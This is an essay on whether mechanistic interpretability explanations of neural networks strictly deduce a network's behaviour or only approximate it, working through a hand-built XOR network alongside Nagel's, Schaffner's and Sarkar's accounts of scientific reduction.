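# Do interpretability explanations of neural networks deduce behaviour or only approximate it?

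## What is explained, and why computing the output does not explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by what its parts do. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. These values are set by training on examples, not chosen by a programmer, so the people who build a network usually do not know how it gets its results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, contrasts this work, which studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, with older research into why a model made one particular decision.

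Any such explanation connects a description of the parts to a description of the behaviour. In philosophy of science, a reduction explains one theory or description by another that is taken to be more basic. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about how strict the connection between the two must be. For neural networks, the question is whether the description of the behaviour follows logically from the description of the parts or is only close to something that does.

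### The parts of a network

The simplest kind of network is a feedforward network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole thing as a single formula. With two layers it comes to

f(x) = σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies its incoming list by a table of numbers W, adds a list b, and applies a fixed function σ to every entry. σ is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of W are the weights and the entries of b are the biases, though people often call both "the weights". Weights and biases stay fixed after training. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which change from one input to the next.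 A neuron is one position in a layer, with its own incoming weights and activation.

Language models also have attention heads, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier token, then adds in a mixture weighted by those amounts.

Neurons and heads are units of the network's design, but they need not match recognisable jobs. Sharkey and colleagues report that a single neuron or head can respond to several kinds of thing. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often spread over many neurons, that a researcher takes to stand for something, such as a concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" for the thing in the input, such as the bridge in the photograph, and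 that this causes confusion. Below, "feature" always means the pattern inside the network, and "component" means any weight, neuron, head or feature.

A circuit is a set of connected components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. One common way to test such a claim is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a fixed or average value, and seeing what changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress how little an ablation establishes. It can show that a component matters, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same result. Later parts of the network can also make up for the loss, more on some inputs than on others.

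### A network small enough to work by hand

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, contains a network with just two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). It computes "exclusive or", or XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. With x₁ and x₂ as inputs and y as output, the network is

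h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

Both neurons depend on the inputs only through their sum, s. If each input is 0 or 1, then s is 0, 1 or 2, so there are three cases to check.

| Inputs | s | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

So on inputs of 0 and 1, the output is 1 exactly when one input is 1. This is a strict derivation, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion and nothing is approximated.

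For the input (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 1, so h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. The XOR rule does not cover this input because it applies only when each number is 0 or 1. The rule would be false if we extended it to all inputs. At (1, 0.5), exactly one input is 1, so the rule gives 1, but the network's output is 0.5.

A description in three parts covers every input. When s is below 0, the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, the output equals s. Above 1, it equals s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. The output therefore rises to a peak at s = 1, then falls, reaching zero at s = 2 and going negative after that. The XOR rule describes only the points at s = 0, 1 and 2, and it relies on a convention that is not in the weights, which is to read 1 as "true" and 0 as "false".

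The example also shows why ablations need careful interpretation. The equations show that h₂ lowers the output only when both inputs are on, and they show this far more clearly than either of two ablations. If h₂ is set to zero, the outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the last has changed. If h₂ is instead replaced with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, the outputs become −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and all four are wrong. Someone who saw only the second result might think h₂ was involved in every case.

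These weights were chosen by hand, and according to the textbook, training would usually not find a solution with such clean whole numbers. Suppose training had produced 1.9 where the last line has 2. Then (1, 1) gives 0.1, so the output is no longer 0 whenever the inputs match. We could say that the output is roughly 0 in those cases, which is an approximation. Or we could restate the behaviour by saying that the output is above 0.5 if and only if exactly one input is 1. That statement follows from the new weights by strict deduction, just as the old one did from the old weights. Whether an explanation deduces a behaviour or approximates it thus depends partly on how we describe the behaviour.

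### What "behaviour" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a behaviour is one output for one input. For a language model, this output is a list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model, which produces these probabilities, from the system around it, which picks a token, runs the model again and may call on other tools. Mechanistic explanations are of the model, so they do not by themselves explain what the whole system does, such as writing a reply in a chat window.

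"Behaviour" often means a score over many inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses one such score, circuit error, which is the share of test inputs on which a circuit running alone gives a different output from the full network. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an error of zero on all four shows that the circuit always matches the network. But an error of zero on ten thousand sentences does not show that the two match on any other sentence, and an error of 10 per cent does not even identify the inputs on which they differ.

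But people mostly want explanations of rules in human terms, such as that the network computes XOR, or that it completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives the gift. A list of weights does not contain words like "person" and "receives". Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the phenomenon precisely enough to settle what an explanation must capture. This is sensible because an explanation may account for the score without accounting for the rule.

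Even an exact description of a network's behaviour does not determine a single explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. They also found many ways of assigning logic gates (AND, OR and so on) to each circuit's neurons that fitted the activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit and 45,543 in total. I would not read that as tens of thousands of different strategies, since the search counts two circuits as distinct even if they differ by a single connection. But most of the assignments conflict with one another. When the team varied the width of the layers, no network had exactly one interpretation of this kind. The same search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten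 0s from 1s.

### A proof that nobody wants

A network's weights and input together determine its output, with two exceptions in practice that matter little here. Computers round numbers, so the same sum done in a different order can differ in its last digits, and a chat system usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Running the network and writing down each step gives a deduction of any output, however large the network is.

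Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation". They note that it formally proves that the network gives this output for this input, but is typically a bad explanation, neither concise nor illuminating. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that one could in principle write out a language model as a giant composite function, but that this on its own would be useless for explaining what the model does in specific contexts. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the idea that describing a model as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction can settle what it is capable of. Grzankowski (2024) similarly objects in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that appealing to next-token prediction leaves simple questions about a model's particular answers with no clear reply.

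Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers have every weight and operation of an image classifier but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make much the same point about a network's parts when they say that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial.

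They are not right about every network. The three equations above are a complete mathematical description of the XOR network, and they explain its behaviour very well, at least to a reader who notices that only the sum matters. So the problem with the giant composite function cannot be that it is mathematical. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the problem to its size. They compare it with noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough never to lose, even though there are 255,168 possible games. For them, a description that nobody can compress to something like those three rules does not give meaningful understanding.

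Size is the main reason that computing the output does not explain it, but I think there is another. We could have proved the XOR rule by running the network on all four inputs. That proof is as valid and as short as the argument from the sum, but a reader who had only the four runs would know that the rule holds without knowing why, and could not predict the output at (0.5, 0.5). The argument from the sum rests on a fact about the components that holds for all inputs. For larger networks, this kind of argument is the only option because there are too many inputs to run. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take about 10²³⁶ forms.

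This is a problem for one popular definition of success. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. If prediction were all that mattered, a copy of the weights would fully meet this standard. The definition therefore depends on what counts as "knowledge of its mechanisms", and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

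The full set of weights is enough to answer every causal question about a network, since one can change a weight, run the network again, and compare the outputs. It therefore already contains the causal structure that Millière and Buckner would say is missing. On the view they adopt, a cause is roughly something whose alteration would alter the effect, and by that standard nearly every weight is a cause of the output. The full description lacks a selection among these causes. An explanation picks out a few components and leaves out the rest, so its conclusion may no longer follow exactly.

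### Nothing but components

Whether a network is anything more than its components is a separate question. Hardly anyone thinks it is more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a network's properties "supervene" on low-level mathematical facts, which means that two networks could not differ in their properties without differing in some of those facts. Williams and colleagues defend interpretability researchers against the charge of being "reductionist", arguing that someone who explains by mechanisms need not treat the lower level as more real or more important. Both points could be true whether explanations deduce a network's behaviour or only approximate it.

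That question is about descriptions. A person can agree that a language model consists only of weights and arithmetic and still doubt that any statement about attention heads and features explains why it translates French correctly. Similarly, a gas consists only of particles, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

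Philosophers have detailed accounts of when one description explains another, but no published work seems to apply them closely to explanations of networks. The closest is Freeborn's, which uses the tradition that began with the philosopher Ernest Nagel to ask what a network understands about the world, rather than what researchers understand about the network. Anyone who wants to apply the accounts to researchers' explanations has to work from the published cases.

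According to Nagel, a description of the components explains the behaviour when a description of the behaviour follows from it by strict deduction, using bridge laws, which are statements that link the terms of the two descriptions. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar holds that the description of the components can explain the behaviour even when some of the steps from one description to the other are approximations.

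## Nagel's model: deduction with bridge laws

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel defines a reduction as the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually one developed for a different subject. His main example is the explanation of thermodynamics by the mechanics of molecules. He had published an earlier version of the model in 1949, and he returned to it in 1970 to deal with objections.

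The model has the same structure as the deductive-nomological account of explanation, which Carl Hempel set out with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. On this account, we explain something by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law ("nomological" means having to do with laws). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of a falling body, whose acceleration we can deduce from Newton's laws and a description of how the fall began. We can also explain a law by deducing it from other laws. Nagel's reductions are explanations of this kind, but the two sets of laws may use different words.

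According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, the model's greatest advantage is that deduction preserves truth. A successful reduction therefore shows why the reduced theory works and why we may keep using it.

Nagel's definition covers experimental laws as well as theories, though some philosophers object that the model applies only to full theories, which biology and neuroscience mostly lack. Nobody has a theory of a particular network's behaviour either, but a rule that holds for a whole class of inputs, such as the XOR rule, can take the place of an experimental law.

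### Two conditions on the deduction

Nagel calls a reduction homogeneous when the reducing theory already contains all the terms of the reduced theory. Galileo described how bodies fall near the ground, and Newton later accounted for both falling bodies and planets with one theory. Both men wrote about distances, times and accelerations, so Nagel thinks that reducing Galileo's law to Newton's theory raises no special puzzle. In a heterogeneous reduction, the reduced theory contains at least one term that the reducing theory lacks. For example, the mechanics of molecules does not include the term "temperature".

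The XOR network with two hidden neurons illustrates both. When the sum s of its inputs is above 1, its output is 2 − s. That statement uses the same vocabulary as the weights and follows from them alone. The statement that the network computes "exclusive or" is about truth and falsity, terms that don't occur in the equations.

Nagel sees a logical difficulty with new terms because, with a few exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is missing from the premises. One exception is that any statement P implies "P or Q", where Q can be about anything. Nagel replies that nobody could derive the gas law this way, because the same method would yield its denial just as easily.

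Nagel therefore sets two conditions. Connectability requires added assumptions, called bridge laws, that link each term found only in the reduced theory to terms in the reducing theory. Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and the bridge laws. A theory can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, we may know what temperature corresponds to and still be unable to deduce any law about it.

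Nagel applies the point to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could predict everything because it knew the position and motion of every particle. Nagel says Laplace was wrong, at least if the intelligence reasons by the rules of logic. It could calculate every future position, but it could not deduce any statement about temperature without a premise that mentions temperature. Similarly, someone who can run a network on any input can work out every activation and output number, but needs at least one further premise to conclude that the network computes XOR.

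Nagel also wants both theories to consist of explicit statements whose terms have fixed meanings, though he admits that hardly any active science meets this standard. In explanations of neural networks, the weights are as explicit as any premises in science, but descriptions of the behaviour often use everyday words that nobody has defined for the purpose.

### The gas law, step by step

Nagel derives the law pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V is its volume, N is the number of molecules, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T is the absolute temperature, measured from absolute zero. If we halve the volume of a gas and keep its temperature the same, its pressure doubles.

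A cubical box with sides of length L contains N molecules, each of mass m. Let v be the speed of a molecule and vₓ the component of its velocity at right angles to one chosen wall. Angle brackets mean an average over all the molecules. The derivation below adds a few elementary steps to the one in Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, which follows Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

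| Step | Result | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A molecule that hits the wall bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ | Mechanics, with the auxiliary assumption that collisions are perfectly elastic |
| 2 | The molecule hits the same wall again after a time 2L/vₓ | Mechanics, with the auxiliary assumptions that molecules have negligible size and exert no forces except on impact |
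| 3 | Its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L, and its share of the pressure is mvₓ²/V | Mechanics: force is the momentum transferred per second, and pressure is force per unit of area |
| 4 | The total pressure is p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V | Addition over all N molecules |
| 5 | ⟨vₓ²⟩ = ⟨v²⟩/3 | Auxiliary statistical assumption: molecules move equally in all directions |
| 6 | pV = (2/3)NE | Mechanics: the mean kinetic energy E of a molecule is ½m⟨v²⟩ |
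| 7 | E = (3/2)kT | Bridge law |
| 8 | pV = NkT | Deduction from steps 6 and 7 |

Nagel's own statistical assumption is more elaborate. He divides the container and the range of possible velocities into many small cells, and assumes that a molecule is equally likely to be in any of them, wherever the other molecules are. In this derivation, the assumption ensures that no direction is special.

The first six steps are only about motion, and temperature first appears in step 7. No step is approximate, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the law exactly as it stands. Some of the premises are false of real gases, whose molecules have a size and attract one another. This is idealisation rather than approximation, because the falsehood is in the premises and the reasoning from them is exact.

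The bridge law needs support, and Tešić repeats Feynman's argument for it. Two gases share a container, with a sliding piston between them. The piston moves until the pressures on both sides are equal, but it keeps jiggling because molecules strike it at irregular moments. If the molecules on one side have more energy on average, the jiggling piston passes some of it to the other side. The transfer stops when the mean kinetic energies are equal. Two bodies that have stopped exchanging heat also have the same temperature, so the gases have equal temperatures when their mean kinetic energies are equal. The constant k adjusts the result to the scale of our thermometers.

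### Whether temperature is mean kinetic energy

People often shorten the bridge law to "temperature is mean kinetic energy". Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, argues that this is wrong. The molecules of a gas have a mean kinetic energy whatever state the gas is in, but a gas has a temperature only at equilibrium. When a jet of hot gas enters a box of cold gas, the molecules in the box immediately have a mean kinetic energy, but the gas has no single temperature until the hot and cold gas have mixed.

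The bridge law therefore holds only for gases at equilibrium. In terms of molecules, equilibrium means that the energies follow the Boltzmann distribution:

nᵢ = n₀ · e^(−Uᵢ/kT)

Here nᵢ is the number of molecules with energy Uᵢ, and n₀ is the number with the lowest energy. Fewer molecules have higher energies, and the temperature T determines how quickly the number falls as energy increases. So defining temperature as the mean kinetic energy of molecules with this distribution uses temperature in its own definition.

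Needham finds the same dependence in the usual proof of the formula. Physicists count the ways the molecules can share their total energy to get nᵢ = n₀ · e^(βUᵢ), with β still unknown. From the same count they derive an expression for the entropy of the gas, which changes with total energy at the rate −kβ. They then need thermodynamics, in which this rate equals 1/T, to conclude that β is −1/kT. Needham takes this as evidence that the two theories complement each other and that neither reduces to the other.

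The objection succeeds against the definition but does less harm to the derivation of the gas law. That law applies only at equilibrium, so the derivation needs a bridge law only for that case. We can also describe the form of the distribution using β, without mentioning temperature. The remaining claim, that β equals −1/kT, is another bridge law, and Nagel never thought that mechanics could supply bridge laws.

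### Meanings, conventions or facts

A bridge law could be an analysis of what a word means, a convention, or an empirical hypothesis. Nagel rules out the first option for temperature, because people who say that milk has a temperature of 10 °C understand the word, and most of them are not saying anything about molecules.

He sees a case for each of the other two options. No instrument measures the mean kinetic energy of molecules directly, so it can seem that physicists just stipulate that temperature is a measure of it. But they can also calculate this energy from other data, such as a gas's viscosity or thermal conductivity, and check whether the result is proportional to the thermometer reading. Nagel concludes that the answer depends on how one presents the theory. If temperature is the only measurable quantity the theory connects to, the link is a convention, because no observation could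 count against it. If the theory also connects to other measurable quantities, the link to temperature is a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

In the XOR network, reading 1 as "true" is a convention, so no experiment could prove it wrong. The claim that some feature in an image classifier stands for dogs could be either a convention or a hypothesis. It is a hypothesis only if evidence independent of the explanation that uses it could support or undermine it.

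Redefining temperature as mean kinetic energy makes the bridge law true by definition, but deriving the gas law still requires a further premise. Nagel describes this use of redefinition as "unwitting double talk". The gas law is about temperature in the old sense, as thermometers measure it, so we need to add that whatever has a temperature in the old sense also has the corresponding temperature in the new one. Without that premise, we have derived a sentence that looks like the gas law but means something else.

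### The form of a bridge law

Needham argues that Nagel asked only for links that make the deduction possible, and that a one-way conditional, "if A, then B", is often enough. Many critics of reduction assume instead that a bridge law must be a biconditional, "A if and only if B". They object that biconditionals are hard to find, for instance because different physical arrangements can produce the same higher-level property.

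The XOR network bears this out. From the weights we can deduce that when s is 1, the output is 1. To derive the rule that the network answers "true" when exactly one statement is true, we need two links:

- If exactly one of the statements is true, then s is 1.
- If the output is 1, then the answer is "true".

The derivation is valid even though the converse of the first link is false. The input (0.5, 0.5), for example, also sums to 1 but does not represent a pair of true or false statements.

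The direction of the conditional matters. Nagel warns that with only "if B, then A", we cannot in general replace A by B in a law, and so cannot in general derive the law. Suppose a certain molecular state always produces a certain disease. We can then say what happens to patients in that state, but a law about everyone with the disease also covers anyone who got it some other way.

Other philosophers want something stronger than a biconditional. Robert Causey argued in 1972 that "if and only if" expresses only a correlation, and that a real explanation requires the two properties to be identical. The usual example is that physicists say light waves are electromagnetic waves, not that the two always occur together. The argument has some merit, because we can still ask why two properties always occur together unless they are the same property. Needham objects that Causey never says what, beyond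 correlation, makes two properties identical.

Nagel seems not to have insisted on a single account of bridge laws. In 1970 he allowed them to state either that two properties are identical or that there is a lawlike relation between the things that have them. Sarkar, in *Nagel on reduction* (2015), describes him as a pluralist about both the form and the status of bridge laws. Klein, in *Reduction without reductionism* (2009), thinks the connectability condition is worth keeping but the rest of Nagel's framework is not.

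### The premises that bridge laws add

Whatever their form, bridge laws are extra premises, and Needham thinks philosophers have not taken this seriously enough. Mechanics implies the gas law only together with several assumptions about molecules and a statement about temperature, so the real reducing theory is all these premises together. That theory already contains every term of the gas law, including "temperature", so for Needham the distinction between homogeneous and heterogeneous reductions disappears.

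Some of the extra premises may have little to support them. People who say that physicists have reduced thermodynamics as a whole to mechanics leave out substantial additional hypotheses. Needham cites the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, who reviewed the research in 1993 and suggested that the only motive for adopting them was the hope of completing the reduction.

Needham sees this as a reason to keep Nagel's requirement of deduction, because we find out what we have assumed by deducing. He compares this with geometry, where people believed for two thousand years that Euclid's axioms were enough to prove Euclid's theorems. When David Hilbert insisted on writing out every step, he found gaps that he could fill only by adding axioms, some of them long and complicated. Causal explanations offer no such check, according to Needham, because they pick out one factor among many and leave the rest unstated.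 A claim that a certain attention head causes a certain output likewise does not list what else in the network has to be in place.

Requiring deduction is not enough, however. Needham points out that one available bridge law is "if the reducing theory is true, then the reduced theory is true". With this premise, the deduction takes one line. So we learn very little from the fact that a behaviour can be validly deduced from the components. We have to ask what reason there is to believe the premises.

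### Excluding the trivial cases

Nagel was aware of this, and added conditions that are not about logic. There must be evidence for the premises, though they need not be certain, and the reduction has to achieve something beyond the deduction. If only the gas law followed from the theory of molecules, Nagel says, the theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". The bridge law about temperature would then be an arbitrary addition, supported only by the law it helped to derive.

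In fact the theory does much more. Physicists can drop the assumptions that molecules have no size and do not attract one another, and keep the rest. They then derive the van der Waals law:

(p + aN²/V²)(V − bN) = NkT

The number b allows for the space each molecule takes up, and a for the attraction between molecules. If both are zero, the equation is the old gas law. The equation is more accurate than the old law for real gases, so the theory has corrected the law it was meant to explain.

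The theory also connects results that had seemed unrelated. The constant in the gas law, like constants in other laws, depends on the number of molecules in a given quantity of gas. Scientists can calculate that number from measurements of heat, from the jittering of small particles in a liquid (Brownian motion) or from the structure of crystals, and the answers agree closely. Evidence for one of these laws therefore supports the others.

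Conditions of this kind would be useful for networks. Méloux and colleagues found many assignments of logic gates for a single XOR circuit. These are in effect rival sets of bridge laws, and the logical conditions do not favour any of them. Choosing between them would require finding out which one also predicts something it was not made to fit, such as the effect of altering a weight.

Under Nagel's conditions, whether one theory reduces to another also depends on the date. Nagel says thermodynamics reduces to the later mechanics that includes assumptions about molecules and probability, but not to the mechanics of 1700. A reduction may also be possible but useless. If biology reduced to quantum mechanics, biologists would still do better to study heredity with a theory of genes, because the quantum calculations would be too cumbersome. A language model can likewise be written out as one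 enormous formula, but the formula would be too cumbersome to use for studying the model's behaviour.

Treating reduction as only deduction also raises three formal objections. Every theory would reduce to itself, because every theory implies itself. Every theory would also reduce to any inconsistent theory, because a contradiction implies everything. And two theories could reduce to each other, although a reduction ought to run in one direction. For example, if we replace kT with (2/3)E in the gas law pV = NkT, using the same bridge law, we get pV = (2/3)NE. We have then deduced the statement about molecules from the statement about temperature.

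The extra conditions answer the first two objections, because a theory that "explains" itself yields no new laws and no evidence could support a theory that contradicts itself. The reply to the third is that we prefer to explain the gas law by molecules because the theory of molecules has many other consequences, such as the van der Waals law, that do not follow from the gas law. This reason is sensible, but it comes from comparing the two theories as wholes, not from the derivation of the gas law. Van Riel, in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model*, argues that Nagel's official model of reduction conflicts with his more careful remarks about it, and tries to build a better model from those remarks. Butterfield, in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), uses "reduction" to mean deducibility with suitable definitions or bridge principles, partly by stipulation, because that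 relation is comparatively precise.

### When the old law is false

A more serious objection is that even Nagel's best examples are not deductions. According to Galileo, a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration. According to Newton, the acceleration depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth:

a(h) = g · R²/(R + h)²

Here h is the height above the ground, R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, and g is the acceleration at ground level. At a height of 10 kilometres, the acceleration is about 0.3 per cent smaller than on the ground. Suppose someone drops a stone from 100 metres with no air resistance. When it should land by Galileo's law, it is still about 2.6 millimetres above the ground by Newton's. The difference is small, but the two laws still contradict each other. If Newton's theory is true, Galileo's law is false, and true premises cannot imply a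 false conclusion.

Decades before Nagel's book, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made the same point about the planets. Johannes Kepler's laws describe their orbits as ellipses. On Newton's theory, an orbit would be an exact ellipse only if the planet and the Sun were alone, but the planets also pull on one another. Needham quotes Duhem as concluding that "If Newton's theory is correct, Kepler's laws are necessarily false". Sklar made a similar objection to Nagel in 1967, and suggested that a new theory often explains why the old one seemed correct.

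Paul Feyerabend went much further in 1962, arguing that a theory's principles determine what its words mean. Kepler and Newton would then mean different things even when they used the same words, and no bridge law or deduction could connect their theories. Needham thinks this does not follow, because different principles may still pick out the same thing.

He prefers Duhem's own view, that Kepler's laws are approximately true by the standard of Newton's theory. Kepler relied on observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were accurate to two or three minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Copernicus had considered an error of ten minutes tolerable. Kepler knew that the data supported an ellipse only within such limits. His claim, read with its margin of error, need not contradict Newton.

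We can weaken Galileo's law in the same way. It follows strictly from Newton's formula that acceleration stays within 0.4 per cent of its ground-level value up to a height of 10 kilometres. We also weaken the XOR rule when we restate it with a threshold of 0.5 because one weight is slightly off. In both cases weakening the conclusion gives us a deduction, but logic does not settle whether the weaker statement is still the one we wanted to explain.

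### Three ways to make room for approximation

Nagel responded in 1970 by accepting that reductions involve approximations and placing them among the auxiliary assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physics. For the falling body, we could add the premise that the height is zero compared with the Earth's radius, so that Newton's formula gives an exactly constant acceleration. The deduction is valid again, but the new premise is false for every real fall. Deduction guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true, so this change keeps the form of Nagel's model but loses its greatest advantage. The same entry mentions the complaint that the model is too liberal because it puts no limits on auxiliary assumptions.

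Needham would relax the requirement of deduction slightly, to admit purely numerical methods such as those astronomers use to calculate orbits when no exact solution exists. Any further assumption about the physical situation must be listed as a premise, along with any limit on where the result holds. The standard formula for a pendulum, for example, treats the sine of an angle as equal to the angle (measured in radians). The error is about 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees and nearly 5 per cent at 30, so the formula must be restricted to small swings. Because of such limits, if one theory reduces to a second, and the second to a third, the first may not reduce to the third, since the two steps may hold in different ranges.

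The most influential answer came from the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, who proposed in 1967 that we deduce a corrected version of the old theory. The corrected version must make more accurate predictions than the old theory in almost all cases, and it must show why the old theory was wrong and why it still worked as well as it did. It must also closely resemble the old theory, a relation Schaffner called strong analogy.

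The formula for a(h) meets these conditions. It follows from Newton's theory by strict deduction and is more accurate than Galileo's law. It shows that Galileo went wrong by ignoring the distance to the centre of the Earth, and that this hardly mattered because the falls he studied were so short compared with 6,371 kilometres. Schaffner's main example was from optics. Augustin-Jean Fresnel had found laws for how much light a surface reflects and how much passes through. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived modified versions of these laws from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and their predictions are very close to those of the originals.

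Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, revived this approach and defended it as the right analysis of how theories relate. They argue that the supposed difficulties either disappear on closer inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that do not refute the model. Tešić sets out their version, the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model, in three steps:

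1. Add auxiliary assumptions to the reducing theory and deduce a special version of its laws, such as pV = (2/3)NE.
2. Use bridge laws to replace terms in this version, which gives a corrected form of the reduced theory.
3. Show that the corrected form is strongly analogous to the original.

For the gas law, the corrected form is the same as the original, so the third step is unnecessary.

The model also requires that the auxiliary assumptions not imply the reduced theory by themselves, and that they use concepts that belong to the reducing theory. These limits exclude some of the trivial reductions that Nagel's original version would allow. The model places few restrictions on bridge laws, since they are factual claims and may state mere correlations.

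According to Tešić, Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues hold that the two main aims of reduction are to show that two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one count as evidence for the other. They welcome explanation but don't require it. A deduction of a network's behaviour from its components could therefore satisfy their model without explaining the behaviour. For example, the record of a single run would do this if someone added the right bridge laws.

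Strong analogy also needs defining. Sarkar complained in 1998 that the idea is too vague to characterise reduction precisely. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues reply that the corrected theory must share all the essential terms of the old one and fit the evidence at least as well. This only partly solves the problem, because a theory could use the same terms, fit the evidence far better and still give very different numbers. It would then be odd to say that someone had reduced the old theory.

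For the falling body, we can do better by writing Newton's formula as a series:

a(h) = g · (1 − 2h/R + 3h²/R² − …)

The first term alone is Galileo's law. The second accounts for almost all of the error, 0.3 per cent at 10 kilometres, and the third adds less than a thousandth of a per cent. As h becomes small compared with R, the corrected law approaches Galileo's at a known rate. Thomas Nickles suggested in 1973 that a limit of this kind can replace Schaffner's analogy where such a limit is available and taking it makes physical sense. Here it does, because real falls are short. When nobody can calculate the error, "strongly analogous" means only that the two theories seem close enough to whoever is comparing them.

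None of these proposals removes the 0.3 per cent error. Nagel locates it in a false premise, and Schaffner locates it between the corrected law and the old one. Needham would include it in the argument itself, as a numerical approximation with a stated range.

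## Sarkar's account: explanation by approximation

Unlike Nagel and Schaffner, Sarkar keeps the error as a step in the explanation and asks what kind of step it is. He developed this account for genetics and molecular biology, where exact laws are rare and many explanations include something biologists know is slightly wrong.

### Three kinds of reductionism

In *Models of reduction and categories of reductionism*, Sarkar (1992) sorted earlier accounts of reduction into three categories. Theory reductionism concerns the relation between whole theories, and includes Nagel's and Schaffner's models. Explanatory reductionism concerns whether we can explain what happens at a higher level by what happens at a lower one, even if neither level has a proper theory. Constitutive reductionism concerns what things consist of, such as whether a cell consists only of molecules.

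Knowing what a cell is made of gives biologists, at most, a reason to look for explanations in its molecules. Sarkar also argued that molecular biology may offer explanatory reductions even if no model of theory reduction fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008), one reason for the poor fit is that molecular biology is not a small set of laws from which other facts can be deduced. Biologists often explain a single fact or mechanism using parts of several theories.

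*La propuesta sarkariana y el reduccionismo genético-molecular* (Francese and Folguera, 2021) quotes a more basic complaint Sarkar had about Nagel and Schaffner, that neither model includes the idea that a reduction explains a whole by its parts. Nagel treats the derivation of Galileo's law from Newton's theory as a reduction, just like the derivation of the gas law from the motion of molecules. But molecules are parts of a gas, and nothing in Newton's theory is part of a falling stone in that sense.

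Deduction also requires far more premises than biologists can supply. The same gene can have different effects in different cells, so strictly deducing its effect would require describing everything in the cell that makes a difference. Biologists instead disable one gene, keep other conditions as constant as they can, and see what goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the result as a real explanation, even though nobody has described those conditions in molecular terms.

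### Choosing a representation

In *Genetics and Reductionism*, Sarkar (1998) tries to say what makes an explanation a reduction without committing himself to any one theory of explanation. *An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology* (Kaiser, 2012) sets out four assumptions he does make. An explanation starts from a representation of the system, often a diagram, and one system can have several. It explains a feature of the system as represented. It reaches that feature by reasoning that Sarkar calls a derivation, and how precise the derivation must be varies from one science to another. The explanation also names certain factors as relevant, and the research context determines which ones.

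A bad choice of representation can ruin an explanation. We explained the XOR network by representing its two inputs as their sum. If we had kept only the first input, no explanation would have been possible, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same first input but different outputs.

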